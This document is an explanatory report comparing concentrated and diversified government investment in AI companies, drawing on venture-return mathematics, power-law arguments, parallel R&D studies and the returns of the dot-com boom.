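# Backing one AI company or many: national AI investment and the evidence from earlier technology booms

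## What are the two strategies, and what counts as a return?

Public investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money, computing time and purchasing contracts that governments give to companies and research groups working on AI. A growing number of countries have a plan for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more than half of the new national AI strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies.

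A state that invests in AI companies has to decide how widely to spread its money. A concentrated strategy puts most of it into one or a few companies, while a diversified strategy spreads it over many companies in the same field. Investors faced the same choice in the internet boom of the late 1990s, and venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young private companies, face it with every fund they raise. The choice is more complicated for a state investing in AI because a single serious competitor can cost billions of dollars and because states usually want more than a profit.

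### From one company to none

The most concentrated strategy is to back a single national champion, a domestic company that the government favours in the hope that it will compete worldwide. A short list of perhaps two to five companies still excludes nearly all the others, but the programme can survive one failure.

A contest that narrows falls between the two strategies. The government starts with many small awards, drops the weakest entrants after each round and gives the survivors more. With $500 million, for example, it could give 20 companies $5 million each, then five of them another $40 million each, and finally the best one another $200 million. The winner would receive $245 million, or 49% of the budget, so the money would be nearly as concentrated as if the government had chosen a favourite at the start. But officials would make the large commitment only after watching the companies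 work, and the opening round would use a fifth of the budget.

A broad fund skips most of this ranking and buys small stakes in dozens or hundreds of companies. Its purest form is indexing, which means buying a small stake in every eligible company. The state can also avoid investing in companies altogether by funding shared computers or open tools, such as an open-weight model, which is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It then owns no part of any company that does well.

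Official terms are a poor guide to where a programme falls on this scale. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Trump administration planned to give the title "national champion", which suggests a single firm, to more than two dozen companies.

The racing phrases for the two extremes, "picking the winning horse" and "bet on every horse", are informal and have no known author. They also leave unclear whether the horses are companies or technologies. In *Can AI Success Cost the U.S. Its Edge?*, the legal scholar Tim Wu wrote that American technology strategy looked like "a large wager on a single horse", but he meant AI as a whole, as opposed to batteries, electric vehicles and clean energy. A government that funded fifty AI companies and nothing else would be fully diversified by the definition above but fully concentrated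 by Wu's. *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, called for a "diversified approach" across kinds of AI, covering both large general-purpose models and narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Spreading money over many companies reduces the risk of choosing the wrong company but does little for a government that has chosen the wrong technology.

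### What a government invests and where a country's capital goes

Debate about national AI strategy often confuses what the state spends with what private investors in the country spend. In 2024 the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, defended a proposed $32 billion AI plan by warning that China would get ahead if it invested $50 billion and the United States invested nothing. Kelsey Ritchie Frierson (2024), in *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority*, cautioned that this focus on government spending can mislead. Government figures leave out private AI investment, which by Stanford HAI's count was 23 times as large in the United States as in China in 2025.

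Private figures alone mislead in the other direction because they leave out China's government guidance funds, state-backed vehicles that invest in companies the authorities want to grow. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*, from the newsletter CIW. CIW concludes that the two countries are considerably closer than they appear from private figures. The funds do narrow the gap, but their investment averaged less than $8 billion a year. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in US venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $427 billion.

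JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes American strategy as concentrated on the most capable models and the most advanced chips, and Chinese strategy as centred on getting cheap, good-enough models into wide use at home and abroad. In an essay for CFIR, a Greek council on international relations, Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias compare the two countries to investors. They say the United States has bet mostly on AI, while China holds a portfolio that also includes robotics, shipbuilding, biotechnology and much else. They concede that countries are not investment funds, that China's approach risks waste and overcapacity, and that nobody yet knows which approach will prove better.

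Private investors in the United States are backing a large number of AI companies but putting most of the money into a handful. 虎嗅网's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts US venture investment in the first quarter of 2026 at $267 billion, with five deals making up 73% of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers (companies that train general-purpose models at or near the best level of the day), received 43% of the world's venture money in the first half of the year. Yet the United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to CIW. No ministry chose this pattern, so its success or failure will be weak evidence of how well a government picks companies.

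When the US government has acted as an investor, it has tended to back single firms. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, Richard Gray and Michael Gary interpret the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as a preference for "picking winning firms as opposed to winning sectors". Its export programme, by contrast, supports a wider range of companies. The International Trade Administration (2026), an agency of the US Commerce Department, counted 78 applications from groups of companies seeking official help to sell complete AI packages abroad, and in November the department named a first 33 groups.

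China doesn't purely follow one strategy either. Gray and Gary note that its industrial policy often supports whole sectors, with 80% of the support coming from local governments, and that the companies in a sector then compete hard with one another. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out that Chinese companies are also rushing to build world-class general-purpose models, and that some of their leaders talk of human-level AI much as Americans do. Chinese firms work on efficiency and applications partly out of necessity rather than because China has rejected a concentrated bet, since American export controls on chips and thinner finances make it nearly impossible for them to match American spending on computing. Asia Times compares about $650 billion of capital spending by four American companies in a single year with $53 billion over three years from Alibaba, China's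 most ambitious AI investor.

China's electric vehicle industry also shows why "return" needs a definition. The industry's total profits fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS, while China became a leading exporter. The country gained an industry, but an investor with a stake in every carmaker would have owned a share of shrinking profits.

### How a stake pays off

Shares divide the ownership of a company into equal parts. If a government pays $10 million for new shares in a start-up, and the start-up is then worth $50 million including that money, the government owns 20% of it. Any gain exists only on paper until the government sells its shares for cash, usually after an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, or when a larger company buys the whole business.

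In the meantime the company will probably need to raise more money by selling more new shares. The government keeps the same number of shares but owns a smaller fraction of the company. This is called dilution, and in AI it can be large. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, according to 虎嗅网. If all of that money bought new shares, the buyers got about 14% of the company, and every earlier owner's fraction shrank by the same proportion.

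Suppose the start-up in the example raises money in two later rounds, and the new investors get a quarter of the company each time. The government's 20% stake falls to 15% and then to 11.25%. Eight years after the first investment, a buyer pays $800 million for the company, and the government receives $90 million. Its return multiple, the money it got back divided by the money it put in, is 9x. The company's value rose sixteenfold over the same period, but the government's return was lower because the later rounds diluted its stake.

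The annualised return accounts for time, which a multiple does not. It is the constant yearly growth rate that would have produced the same result. For a multiple M over n years, it equals M^(1/n) − 1, so here it is 9^(1/8) − 1, or about 31.6% a year. If the sale had come after sixteen years, the multiple would still be 9x, but the annualised return would be only 14.7%.

An investor can avoid dilution by buying shares in each new funding round. This costs more each round as the company grows, and a fund with two hundred companies can rarely afford it for all of them. A diversified fund therefore either lets its best stakes shrink or starts choosing which companies to keep funding.

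### Which kinds of support let the state share in a success

This arithmetic applies to equity, where the state buys shares in a company. Equity is the only usual form of public support in which the state's gain grows in proportion to the company's.

A lender can get back at most the loan plus interest, however well the borrower does, and may get nothing if the borrower fails. Some loan contracts add warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, so that the lender can also gain if the shares rise above that price. A grant normally brings the state no repayment. Free or cheap computing time is a grant in kind, because the state pays for the machines that companies use. Brookings suggests both grants and subsidised computing for American laboratories and start-ups that build open models. When the state buys from a company, it gets a product, and the company gets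 revenue and a reference to show other buyers, but the company's ownership does not change.

The help offered to the 33 American export groups gives the government no stake in the companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists this help as priority in government-to-government talks, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Even if one of the companies grew a hundredfold, the Treasury would not be entitled to any shares through the list.

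The state would still collect taxes from that company, as it does from any profitable business it can tax, including those it never helped. It might also gain through spillovers, which are benefits that go to people other than the investor. A grant with a return multiple of zero may therefore still have succeeded. Evidence from stock markets and venture funds consists almost entirely of multiples and annualised returns, so it applies directly only to programmes that buy equity.

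### Better in which sense?

"Which strategy pays better?" can mean at least three things: which does better on average, which does better in the typical case, or which is less likely to end with nothing. In a simple example, ten companies cost the same to back, one will return 50 times the money invested in it, and the other nine will return nothing. A government can divide its money equally among all ten or put everything on one.

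| Strategy | Average result | Typical (median) result | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes in all ten | 5x | 5x | 0% |
| One company, 10% chance of choosing the winner | 5x | 0x | 90% |
| One company, 20% chance of choosing the winner | 10x | 0x | 80% |
| One company, 60% chance of choosing the winner | 30x | 50x | 40% |

If the government has a 10% chance of picking the winner, which is no better than blind luck, the two strategies have the same average return. Any skill beyond luck gives the concentrated strategy a higher average return, but the government has to be right more than half the time for that strategy to also win in the typical case. The concentrated strategy is also more likely to end with nothing unless the government never makes a mistake, in which case the two strategies tie. If an official is twice as good as chance at spotting winners, concentration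 therefore doubles the average return, even though the programme will probably lose everything.

The right measure depends on how many bets the government can make. An investor who makes hundreds of separate bets will end up close to the average return and can reasonably aim for it. A national AI programme may be a single, unrepeatable bet, which favours the other two measures. But a large state runs many programmes at once, and its taxpayers can absorb the loss from a failed programme more easily than a small country's can.

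The example favors the diversified strategy in two ways. First, it assumes that one of the ten companies wins, but all ten could fail, and then equal stakes in them would also return nothing. Second, it assumes that a tenth of the money buys a tenth of the gain. That is roughly true of shares in existing companies. But if the companies need the state's money to train a model at all, ten awards that each cover a tenth of the cost may produce no model worth having.

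## When does spreading the money beat picking?

Few markets divide neatly into one winner and nine failures. Suppose instead that a government can invest in any of 100 companies at the same price. One will return 150 times the investment, nine will return three times, 25 will return exactly what was invested and 65 will return nothing. A government that puts $1 million into each company spends $100 million and gets back $202 million, or 2.02 times its investment. The biggest winner accounts for $150 million of the $202 million.

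If the government puts the whole $100 million into one company drawn at random, the average return is still 2.02x, because every company is equally likely to be drawn. But the government has a 65% chance of getting nothing back. Holding more companies raises the chance of owning the big winner but reduces the share of the budget invested in it, so the average return stays the same.

| Companies held, drawn at random | Chance of holding the big winner | Average return with it | Average return without it | Overall average |
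|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 150x | 0.53x | 2.02x |
| 10 | 10% | 15.5x | 0.53x | 2.02x |
| 50 | 50% | 3.5x | 0.53x | 2.02x |
| 100 | 100% | 2.02x | – | 2.02x |

The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results vary around their average, falls from 14.9 with one company to 4.5 with ten, 1.5 with fifty and zero with all one hundred.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) models portfolios of 5 to 40 investments. The expected number of unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) rose almost in proportion to the number of investments, while the chance of holding none fell by less and less. This is consistent with the last column because the number of unicorns does not reflect the size of the stakes. On a fixed budget, each of 40 stakes is an eighth as large as each of five, so eight times as many unicorns would produce the same average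 return.

### What skill changes

Now suppose an official finds the big winner one time in fifty, twice as often as chance, and otherwise draws at random from the other 99 companies. The average return on a single pick rises to 0.02 × 150 + 0.98 × 0.525, or about 3.5x, well above the 2.02x from buying every company. But the official still misses the big winner 98% of the time, and about 89% of the time the pick returns less than 2.02x. The official would need to make one pick in each of 35 separate markets to have a better than even chance of finding at least one big winner.

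An official who is good at picking companies can still spread the money. If the official's first ten choices are all twice as likely as chance to be the big winner, equal stakes in the ten average 3.5x, the same as a single pick, and the chance of holding the winner rises from 2% to 20%. The official should therefore keep adding companies as long as each choice is better than a random draw. Adding an eleventh that is no better than random would lower the average towards 2.02x.

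In this market, spreading the money across companies makes returns vary less but does not raise the average return. The same is true in any market where the average return is finite and small stakes earn the same multiple as large ones.

### Othman's case for buying everything

Abe Othman, who was head of data science at AngelList, a platform through which investors back start-ups, made a stronger claim in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019). He argued that investors at the seed stage, a start-up's first outside funding, would increase their expected return by investing in every credible deal, and that anyone who selects with less than perfect foresight would eventually do worse.

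The claim depends on a power law, a distribution in which a very few outcomes are so large that they make up most of the total. For investments that at least return the money put in, the probability density of a multiple x is

p(x) = C·x^(−α), for x ≥ 1,

where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The tail exponent α sets how fast large outcomes become rare. The chance of a multiple above x is x^(−(α−1)), so when α is 2, half as many companies reach 20x as reach 10x, and half as many again reach 40x.

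The average return is therefore finite only when α is above 2. When α is exactly 2, companies returning between 20x and 40x are half as common as those returning between 10x and 20x but return twice as much, so both groups add the same amount to the average. Each further doubling adds that amount again, which makes the average infinite. When α is below 2, each higher group adds more than the one beneath it. When α is above 2, each adds less, and the average is (α−1)/(α−2), which is 2x when α is 3, 4.3x when α is 2.3 and 11x when α is 2.1.

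When the theoretical average return is infinite, the average an investor actually gets tends to grow with the number of companies in the portfolio. Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture*, an essay on a venture-investing blog, attributes this to the largest multiple among n companies, which grows roughly as n^(1/(α−1)). If α is 1.8, the best of 10 successful companies returns about 18x and the best of 1,000 about 5,600x. With equal stakes, the best company alone adds 1.8x to the small portfolio's average and 5.6x to the large one's. If α is 2.3, its contribution falls from about 0.6x in the small portfolio to 0.2x in the large one.

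The essay also shows how such a distribution could arise. If every company's value grows at a continuous rate g, and investors sell each one after a random, exponentially distributed time that averages i years, the multiples follow a power law with α = 1 + 1/(g·i). The few companies that grow for a very long time become enormous. With g at 26% a year and an average of four years before sale, α is 1.96. Faster or longer growth lowers α, which fits Othman's finding that the infinite-average pattern appears only at the seed stage and only after a little over five years.

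Othman's conclusion about pickers follows from the record-breakers. An index always owns the next record-breaker, while a picker with slightly imperfect judgement will sooner or later miss one, and when α is below 2, some are bigger than everything before them combined. The picker could still choose the next one and move ahead again, so "eventually" means that the picker will fall behind at some point, perhaps only temporarily.

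### Does the argument hold in a real market?

A real market contains a finite number of companies, and none can grow without limit. If a start-up worth $10 million can grow to at most $1 trillion, the largest possible multiple is 100,000x. With that ceiling and an α of 1.8, the average multiple among successful companies is 36x. This average is high but finite, so an investor who picks at random has the same expected return however many companies they pick.

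The sample average still grows as the investor adds companies, though. With these numbers, the typical result keeps improving until the investor holds about 10,000 successful companies, far more than any national AI programme is likely to back. A government that cares about the typical result can therefore take Othman's advice seriously, even though the theoretical average is no longer infinite.

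It is also unclear whether α is below 2. In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, Othman (2020) fitted a power law to the profitable deals among 1,808 early-stage investments, including some in rounds later than seed, and got an α of about 2.3, which makes the average return finite. Reaction Wheel lists 16 estimates from venture investing and company growth, ranging from 1.68 to 2.27, and all but two are below 2. But several of these measure revenue or company value rather than returns, and some are based on little data, with errors of 0.1 to 0.2, which can be enough to turn a finite average into an infinite one. Othman also points out that an α below 2, taken literally, would make any early-stage investment worth making at any price, which no government should assume when budgeting.

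His simulations are weaker evidence than they appear that indexing raises the average return. Kauffman Fellows' interview *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) reports that, in the simulations, indexing beats 90–95% of seed investors over ten years, even when those investors have some skill. The 100-company market produces a similar pattern with a finite average. Buying every company there beats about 90% of random ten-company portfolios, though both strategies have the same average return. It also beats about 80% of ten-company portfolios picked with twice the success rate of chance, though those portfolios average 3.5x and buying everything returns 2.02x. A strategy can beat most of its rivals and still earn less than their average, because a few rivals win by a wide margin.

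In practice, an investor who spreads money must still decide which deals are credible, which Othman calls the central question. Investors on AngelList had already chosen to offer the deals in his data. Credibility is hard to judge at the seed stage, when a company may be two founders with a slide presentation and six months of part-time work. Othman suggests asking whether some attainable version of the company could raise its next round from a venture fund, which is itself a judgement about quality. A ministry that announced equal funding for every AI company would have to make the same judgement, probably about worse applicants, because the announcement would attract companies that nobody else wanted to fund.

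### Thiel's case for holding a few

Peter Thiel, who made about $1.1 billion from an early $500,000 investment in Facebook, draws the opposite conclusion from the same power law. He advises investors to hold perhaps seven or eight companies, each of which could repay the whole fund alone. If a fund holds eight equal stakes, each company must be able to return eight times the investment in it. A company likely to return three times the investment would be good by most standards, but it fails this test because several such companies together return less than one giant.

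Reaction Wheel compares Thiel's view with that of Dave McClure, a venture investor who wants portfolios of at least 50 to 100 companies. McClure reasons that if only 1–2% of start-ups become unicorns, a fund with 20 companies will probably own none. Thiel thinks an investor who invests in 100 companies has stopped thinking carefully, because there are not that many companies to believe in strongly. They disagree about how many promising companies exist and whether an investor can recognise them beforehand, and the distribution of returns doesn't settle either question.

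In the worked example, if an official could discard 80 of the 100 companies and be certain that the big winner was among the remaining 20, equal stakes in those 20 would return about 8x. If the shortlist had only a 20% chance of including the winner, the same as a random shortlist, the average return would fall back to 2.02x.

There is little evidence that professional investors can draw up a good shortlist. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) took the portfolios of 8,249 investors and, 1,000 times over, replaced every company with a random one that had raised money in the same year, industry and region. Portfolios with very high multiples were no more common among the real investors than among the random ones, and the share of portfolios with no successes was only about two percentage points lower. They calculated multiples by dividing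 the size of a company's next funding round by the size of its last, which does not measure cash returns, and they caution that some individual managers may still have skill. Their random draws also came only from companies that some investor had already funded, so venture capitalists may be good at telling a credible company from a hopeless one but poor at ranking the credible ones. If so, the finding supports Othman's advice to buy every credible deal and counts against Thiel's shortlist.

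*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) used one venture firm's own scores for the deals it considered and also found the firm's selection noisy. Only 32% of the companies it backed had raised more than $10 million in venture funding, and 13% had raised more than $25 million. The quality of the team explained which companies raised a first $1 million but not which ones succeeded later. The product and the market were better guides to later success.

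### When small stakes buy nothing

All of this assumes that a company can use $1 million as efficiently as $100 million. If a project needs at least $10 million to produce anything, a government with $100 million can back ten of the 100 companies and has a 10% chance of including the big winner. If it needs $50 million, the government can back two. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports a similar result from simulations. When outcomes are very uneven in value, the best number of attempts falls as each attempt becomes more expensive.

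Training a frontier AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars before there is a product. In *Kingmaking*, Zava (2026) calculates that doubling the cost of a first training run removes about two thirds of the investors able to pay for one. A few large backers then choose which companies get to compete. By her analysis, they choose better than the wider market would only if they are skilled enough to make up for the loss of independent opinions. That loss is small where investors all think alike.

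A minimum stake prevents a government from spreading its money across many companies, but it doesn't make officials better at picking winners. The government then has to find more money, share the cost with other investors, accept a high chance of missing the winners, or choose a cheaper part of the industry where $1 million still buys a stake.

### When companies rise and fall together

Buying all 100 companies guaranteed 2.02x because exactly one big winner was certain to appear. Suppose instead that the big winner's success depends on whether the whole technology finds paying customers, so it returns 300x half the time and nothing the other half. The average return is still 2.02x, but a government that owns all 100 companies now gets either 3.52x or 0.52x. It has a 50% chance of losing about half its money, and it can't reduce that risk by buying more AI companies because it already owns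 them all.

In *Beyond Picking Winners*, Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect from 9,255 venture deals. They measured how often deals with similar founders, locations and markets succeeded together, then simulated portfolios of 40 deals. A portfolio spread across several markets averaged 4.44 successes whether or not the simulation linked the deals' outcomes. Linking them raised the chance of no successes from 0.9% to 6.5%, and the chance of ten or more from 1% to about 10%. A portfolio of 40 AI companies gave similar figures.

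The absolute numbers are too optimistic, because about 9% of the deals in the paper's data succeeded, compared with roughly 2% of early-stage deals in general. The paper also counts successes rather than money, and its model leaves out shocks that hit every company at once, such as a rise in interest rates. A state that holds only AI companies therefore probably faces more risk than these figures suggest. Spreading the money protects less when companies are linked, but those links don't make a single pick any safer.

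### Starting several and dropping the losers

So far the government has made all its choices at the start. A contest that narrows can lower the cost of the whole programme.

Nelson (1959) worked out the idea in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, which he wrote for the US Air Force at RAND, a research organisation that advised it. Scherer goes through the example that Nelson published two years later. The Air Force wants one new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the test reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months, though it will still work in the end. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish only one, choosing a good design if it has found any.

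| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one. The second costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which cuts the expected cost of the later work by $12 million. If delay is also given a dollar cost, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that parallel projects suit cases where the government wants a large technical advance, doesn't know which approach is best and can build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. The last condition matters a good deal because, with the same dollar cost for delay, a second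 prototype isn't worthwhile here if each one costs more than $19.2 million.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the obvious alternative of trying the designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes this way, and stopping at the first good one, lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. Parallel work therefore saves time at a higher expected cost, and it is most worthwhile when success is very valuable and any single approach is likely to fail. Working in sequence becomes more attractive when each finished project provides lessons that are useful for the next.

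The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had strong reason to spend money to save time. Scherer recounts that in May 1942 it was supporting five methods of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and that it carried four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the experts considered gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge the most promising. Engineers could not get the centrifuge to work well enough, and the project cancelled its plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A government that had backed only one of the two favourites at the end of 1941 could easily have chosen the centrifuge. However, wartime urgency and an almost unlimited budget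 favoured backing several methods, and few AI programmes could pay for four full-scale attempts.

Staged funding works only if the funder is willing to stop funding a company. Zava argues that large upfront payments reduce the value of stopping, so companies funded this way fail later and at greater cost. South Korea has run its contest for a national AI model in rounds, and its plan at least includes dropping companies.

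A government that buys shares gains less from waiting than the Air Force did in Nelson's analysis. Suppose a first round of funding reveals which 65 of the 100 companies will return nothing. The other 35 would return 5.8x on average at the original price. But if private investors see the same results, they will bid up the survivors' shares to nearly three times that price, which brings the average return on new money back to 2.02x. The Air Force did not face this problem because it paid what the work cost rather than a market price. Investing in stages improves the financial return on shares only if the government learns something before other investors do, or has secured the right to buy more at the old price.

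### How to judge a programme that mostly fails

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The most valuable 10% in each set produced between 48% and 93% of that set's total returns. In the 100-company example, the top ten companies take 88%, which falls within this range.

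They drew two lessons for public programmes. The first is that governments often have to support a sizeable number of projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success. The second is that governments should judge a programme by its few big successes rather than by its many failures. This second lesson is hard to apply, because the managers of a bad programme can always say that the big success is still to come.

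Scherer and Harhoff also found returns so uneven that substantial variation remains however many projects a portfolio holds. A ministry that backed 50 of the 100 companies at random would miss the big winner half the time, and would then get back only about half its money. An auditor who looked only at that loss could not tell whether the ministry had chosen badly or been unlucky.

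## What did the dot-com boom pay to those who spread their bets?

In the late 1990s, investors bought stakes in hundreds of young companies that all depended on one new technology, the internet. Some who spread their money this way did well and others lost most of it, depending mainly on when they bought and what they paid.

The boom accelerated on 9 August 1995, when Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, held its IPO. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, stood at about 1,000 that year. According to the study guide Fiveable, it rose by 85.6% in 1999 and peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. By October 2002 it had dropped to 1,114.11, a loss of 78%. It did not close above its 2000 record until April 2015.

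### Venture investors who started early

Hendershott (2004), in *Net value*, calculated venture capitalists' collective return from the boom. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, report that he studied more than 435 venture-funded dot-coms, and that each dollar invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth about $1.80 at the end of 2001, when the Nasdaq had lost more than half its value. An investor with a share in all of these companies would therefore have made a good profit despite the crash.

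But Hendershott also found that almost all of the gain came from a handful of companies that venture capitalists had funded between 1995 and 1997. The rest of the pool together did little better than break even. Someone who began spreading bets in 1999 could no longer buy the early winners at their early prices, however many companies they backed.

Hendershott's figure is an average per dollar, so companies that raised more money count for more. Investing the same amount in each company would have put relatively more money into small companies, and the result could have been quite different. The end of 2001 was also early to measure returns. Google raised its first venture capital in 1999 and did not go public until 2004, at a value of about $23 billion. A valuation in 2001 could capture little of that gain, so investments from the last years of the boom probably did better than they seemed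 to at the time.

Early investors also found it easier to sell. In CNN Money's *The $1.7 trillion dot.com lesson* (2000), a venture capitalist recalled that the stock market had provided "massive demand" for internet companies created in 1996–98. In 1999 the market filled with new companies that were losing money. Venture funds then became reluctant to put more money into struggling companies that they would have trouble taking public, and began deciding which ones to let fail.

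Companies first funded late in the boom closed at a higher rate. Datamation reported figures from the data firm VentureOne on 1,842 companies that first received venture funding in 1999. About 22% had already gone out of business, compared with an average of 15% for companies first funded in the previous seven years. The older companies had more time to fail, so the gap between companies at the same age was probably wider.

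### Did too much money go to too few companies?

Most records of the boom cover only companies that attracted funding or reached the stock market. To include the others, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller took 1,142 pitches to a single $75 million venture fund in the northeastern United States and narrowed them to 788 internet companies that had launched a product or service.

By 2004, 48% of these companies were still offering their service, either independently or under a new owner. About 14% closed in an average year, close to the 15% a year among American carmakers in the 1900s and television makers in the early 1950s. Some 41% of the companies had raised private funding, and those with venture capital had raised $23.5 million on average. After allowing for each company's age and business model, the researchers found no reliable link between the amount a company had raised and its chance of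 survival.

They blame a belief they call "Get Big Fast". Many investors thought the first company to dominate an online market would shut out its rivals, so a start-up had to put growth ahead of almost everything else. Goldfarb recalled in a 2006 press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust*, that with no proven way to earn a profit online, "everyone did what the other guy was doing".

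The paper models how such a belief can spread even when it is wrong. Venture capitalists invest one after another. Each receives a private, unreliable hint about whether an opportunity suits a large company, a small company or no company, and sees earlier investors' choices but not their hints. After several large bets in a row, the next investor reasonably trusts the pattern more than her own hint and makes another large bet. From then on, everyone would make the same bet whatever their hint, so their choices contain no new information. In the paper's numerical example, five large bets are enough to start this.

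Only results can break the pattern, and in the 1990s they came late. Online shops beat sales forecasts at Christmas 1998, when commentators gave little attention to profits. Investors did not learn until after Christmas 1999 how few internet companies were profitable.

The model also offers a reason why funding collapsed instead of moving to smaller projects. Outside investors learn about failures later than the venture capitalists and cannot tell large bets from small ones. They also know that venture capitalists share in the profits but not the losses. After enough failures, they stop funding any projects. In the example, they withdraw just after the venture capitalists switch to small projects that will succeed. In reality, new commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

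Kirsch and Goldfarb's main example of Get Big Fast is Webvan, an online grocer, whose story they tell with Tim Laseter in strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*. In the first half of 1999 Webvan had revenue of $395,000 and lost $35.1 million. It still signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated warehouses, modelled on an unproven pilot in Oakland. It built three, each with the capacity of 18 supermarkets, ran them at 30–40% of that capacity and filed for bankruptcy in 2001. FreshDirect, another online grocer, learned from such failures and stayed in New York, where it served 250,000 customers from a single centre and was making a profit by 2006.

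Goldfarb and his co-authors conclude that the boom put too much money into too few companies. Without the herding, they think, investors might have funded many small grocers in different cities, each testing a different way to deliver food. More of the companies would have failed, but the failures would have been cheaper and investors would have learned more from them.

### How strong is the case for many small bets?

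The researchers admit that the claim that there were too few companies depends on the survival rate, which in turn depends on which ventures count as having started. They left out 205 internet ventures that never launched anything. Counting those as failures lowers the survival rate from 48% to about 38%. But the researchers also suspected that their sample contained a larger share of weak companies than the industry as a whole, which would make the true rate higher.

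Venture capitalists were also already funding many more companies, going from about 50 internet companies a quarter until mid-1998 to 490 in the first quarter of 2000. The average deal nearly quadrupled in size between early 1996 and the summer of 2000. The researchers argue that venture capitalists should have put smaller amounts into even more companies.

Survival is also a poor guide to profit. A small business can support its founder for decades without ever repaying its investors, and a venture capitalist may close a company that its founder would have kept alive. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore estimated returns for the 138 companies in their sample that had each raised at least $3 million, for a total of $2.92 billion. Of these, 69 had closed, 17 had given investors a chance to cash out, at an average value of $72.6 million, and 52 were still private. The closed and cashed-out companies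 together had an annualised return of −44.5%. If all 52 private companies eventually did as well as the 17, the return on the whole group would be 11.1%, an estimate the researchers considered optimistic.

A typical venture return at the time was 27% a year. To match it, the group would have needed one company that returned $10 billion to investors, as Amazon, eBay or Yahoo had done, but none of the 138 did. The result was much worse than Hendershott's. The difference fits his finding about investment dates, because these companies received most of their money in 1999 and 2000.

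Amazon, the biggest winner of the period, expanded quickly and did not make a full-year profit until 2003, which makes it an awkward case for the critics of Get Big Fast. Laseter, Kirsch and Goldfarb's evidence suggests that rapid growth was a poor plan for most internet companies, but they accept that it can work in some markets. At eBay, for example, more buyers attracted more sellers, who attracted more buyers. An investor who refused to fund any company that planned to grow rapidly would have missed some of the best ones.

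For a government, the practical lesson of the herding model is that fifty companies that all plan to grow in the same way, on the same assumption about customers, are close to a single bet. Goldfarb and his co-authors want investors to spread money over different plans, and the number of companies funded does not measure that spread.

### Public investors who bought late

Most members of the public could buy shares in a dot-com only after its IPO. They usually paid more than the offer price, at which banks sell new shares to selected investors, because the shares often jumped as soon as trading began. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found that technology shares rose by an average of 86.7% on their first day of trading in 1999 and 69.2% in 2000. In both years, only 14% of the technology companies that went public were profitable.

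Share prices had also risen sharply relative to sales. At the end of its first trading day, the median technology company cost 5.7 times its annual sales in 1997 and 43 times in 1999. A 1999 buyer therefore needed about seven and a half times as much sales growth as a 1997 buyer to earn the same return, if shares later settled at the same price relative to sales.

*Initial Public Offerings*, an earlier set of tables (Ritter, 2025), gives the average three-year return from investing an equal amount in every newly listed company at its first closing price. The figures cover all industries, though technology companies made up 78% of the listings in 1999 and 68% in 2000.

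| Year of IPO | Companies | Median price-to-sales ratio, technology companies | Average return over three years | US stock market over the same periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 677 | 8.2 | +25.2% | +82.0% |
| 1997 | 474 | 5.7 | +58.3% | +60.3% |
| 1998 | 283 | 11.9 | +22.9% | +17.8% |
| 1999 | 476 | 43.0 | −47.6% | −15.1% |
| 2000 | 380 | 49.5 | −60.1% | −29.2% |
| 2001 | 80 | 13.4 | +18.0% | +3.4% |
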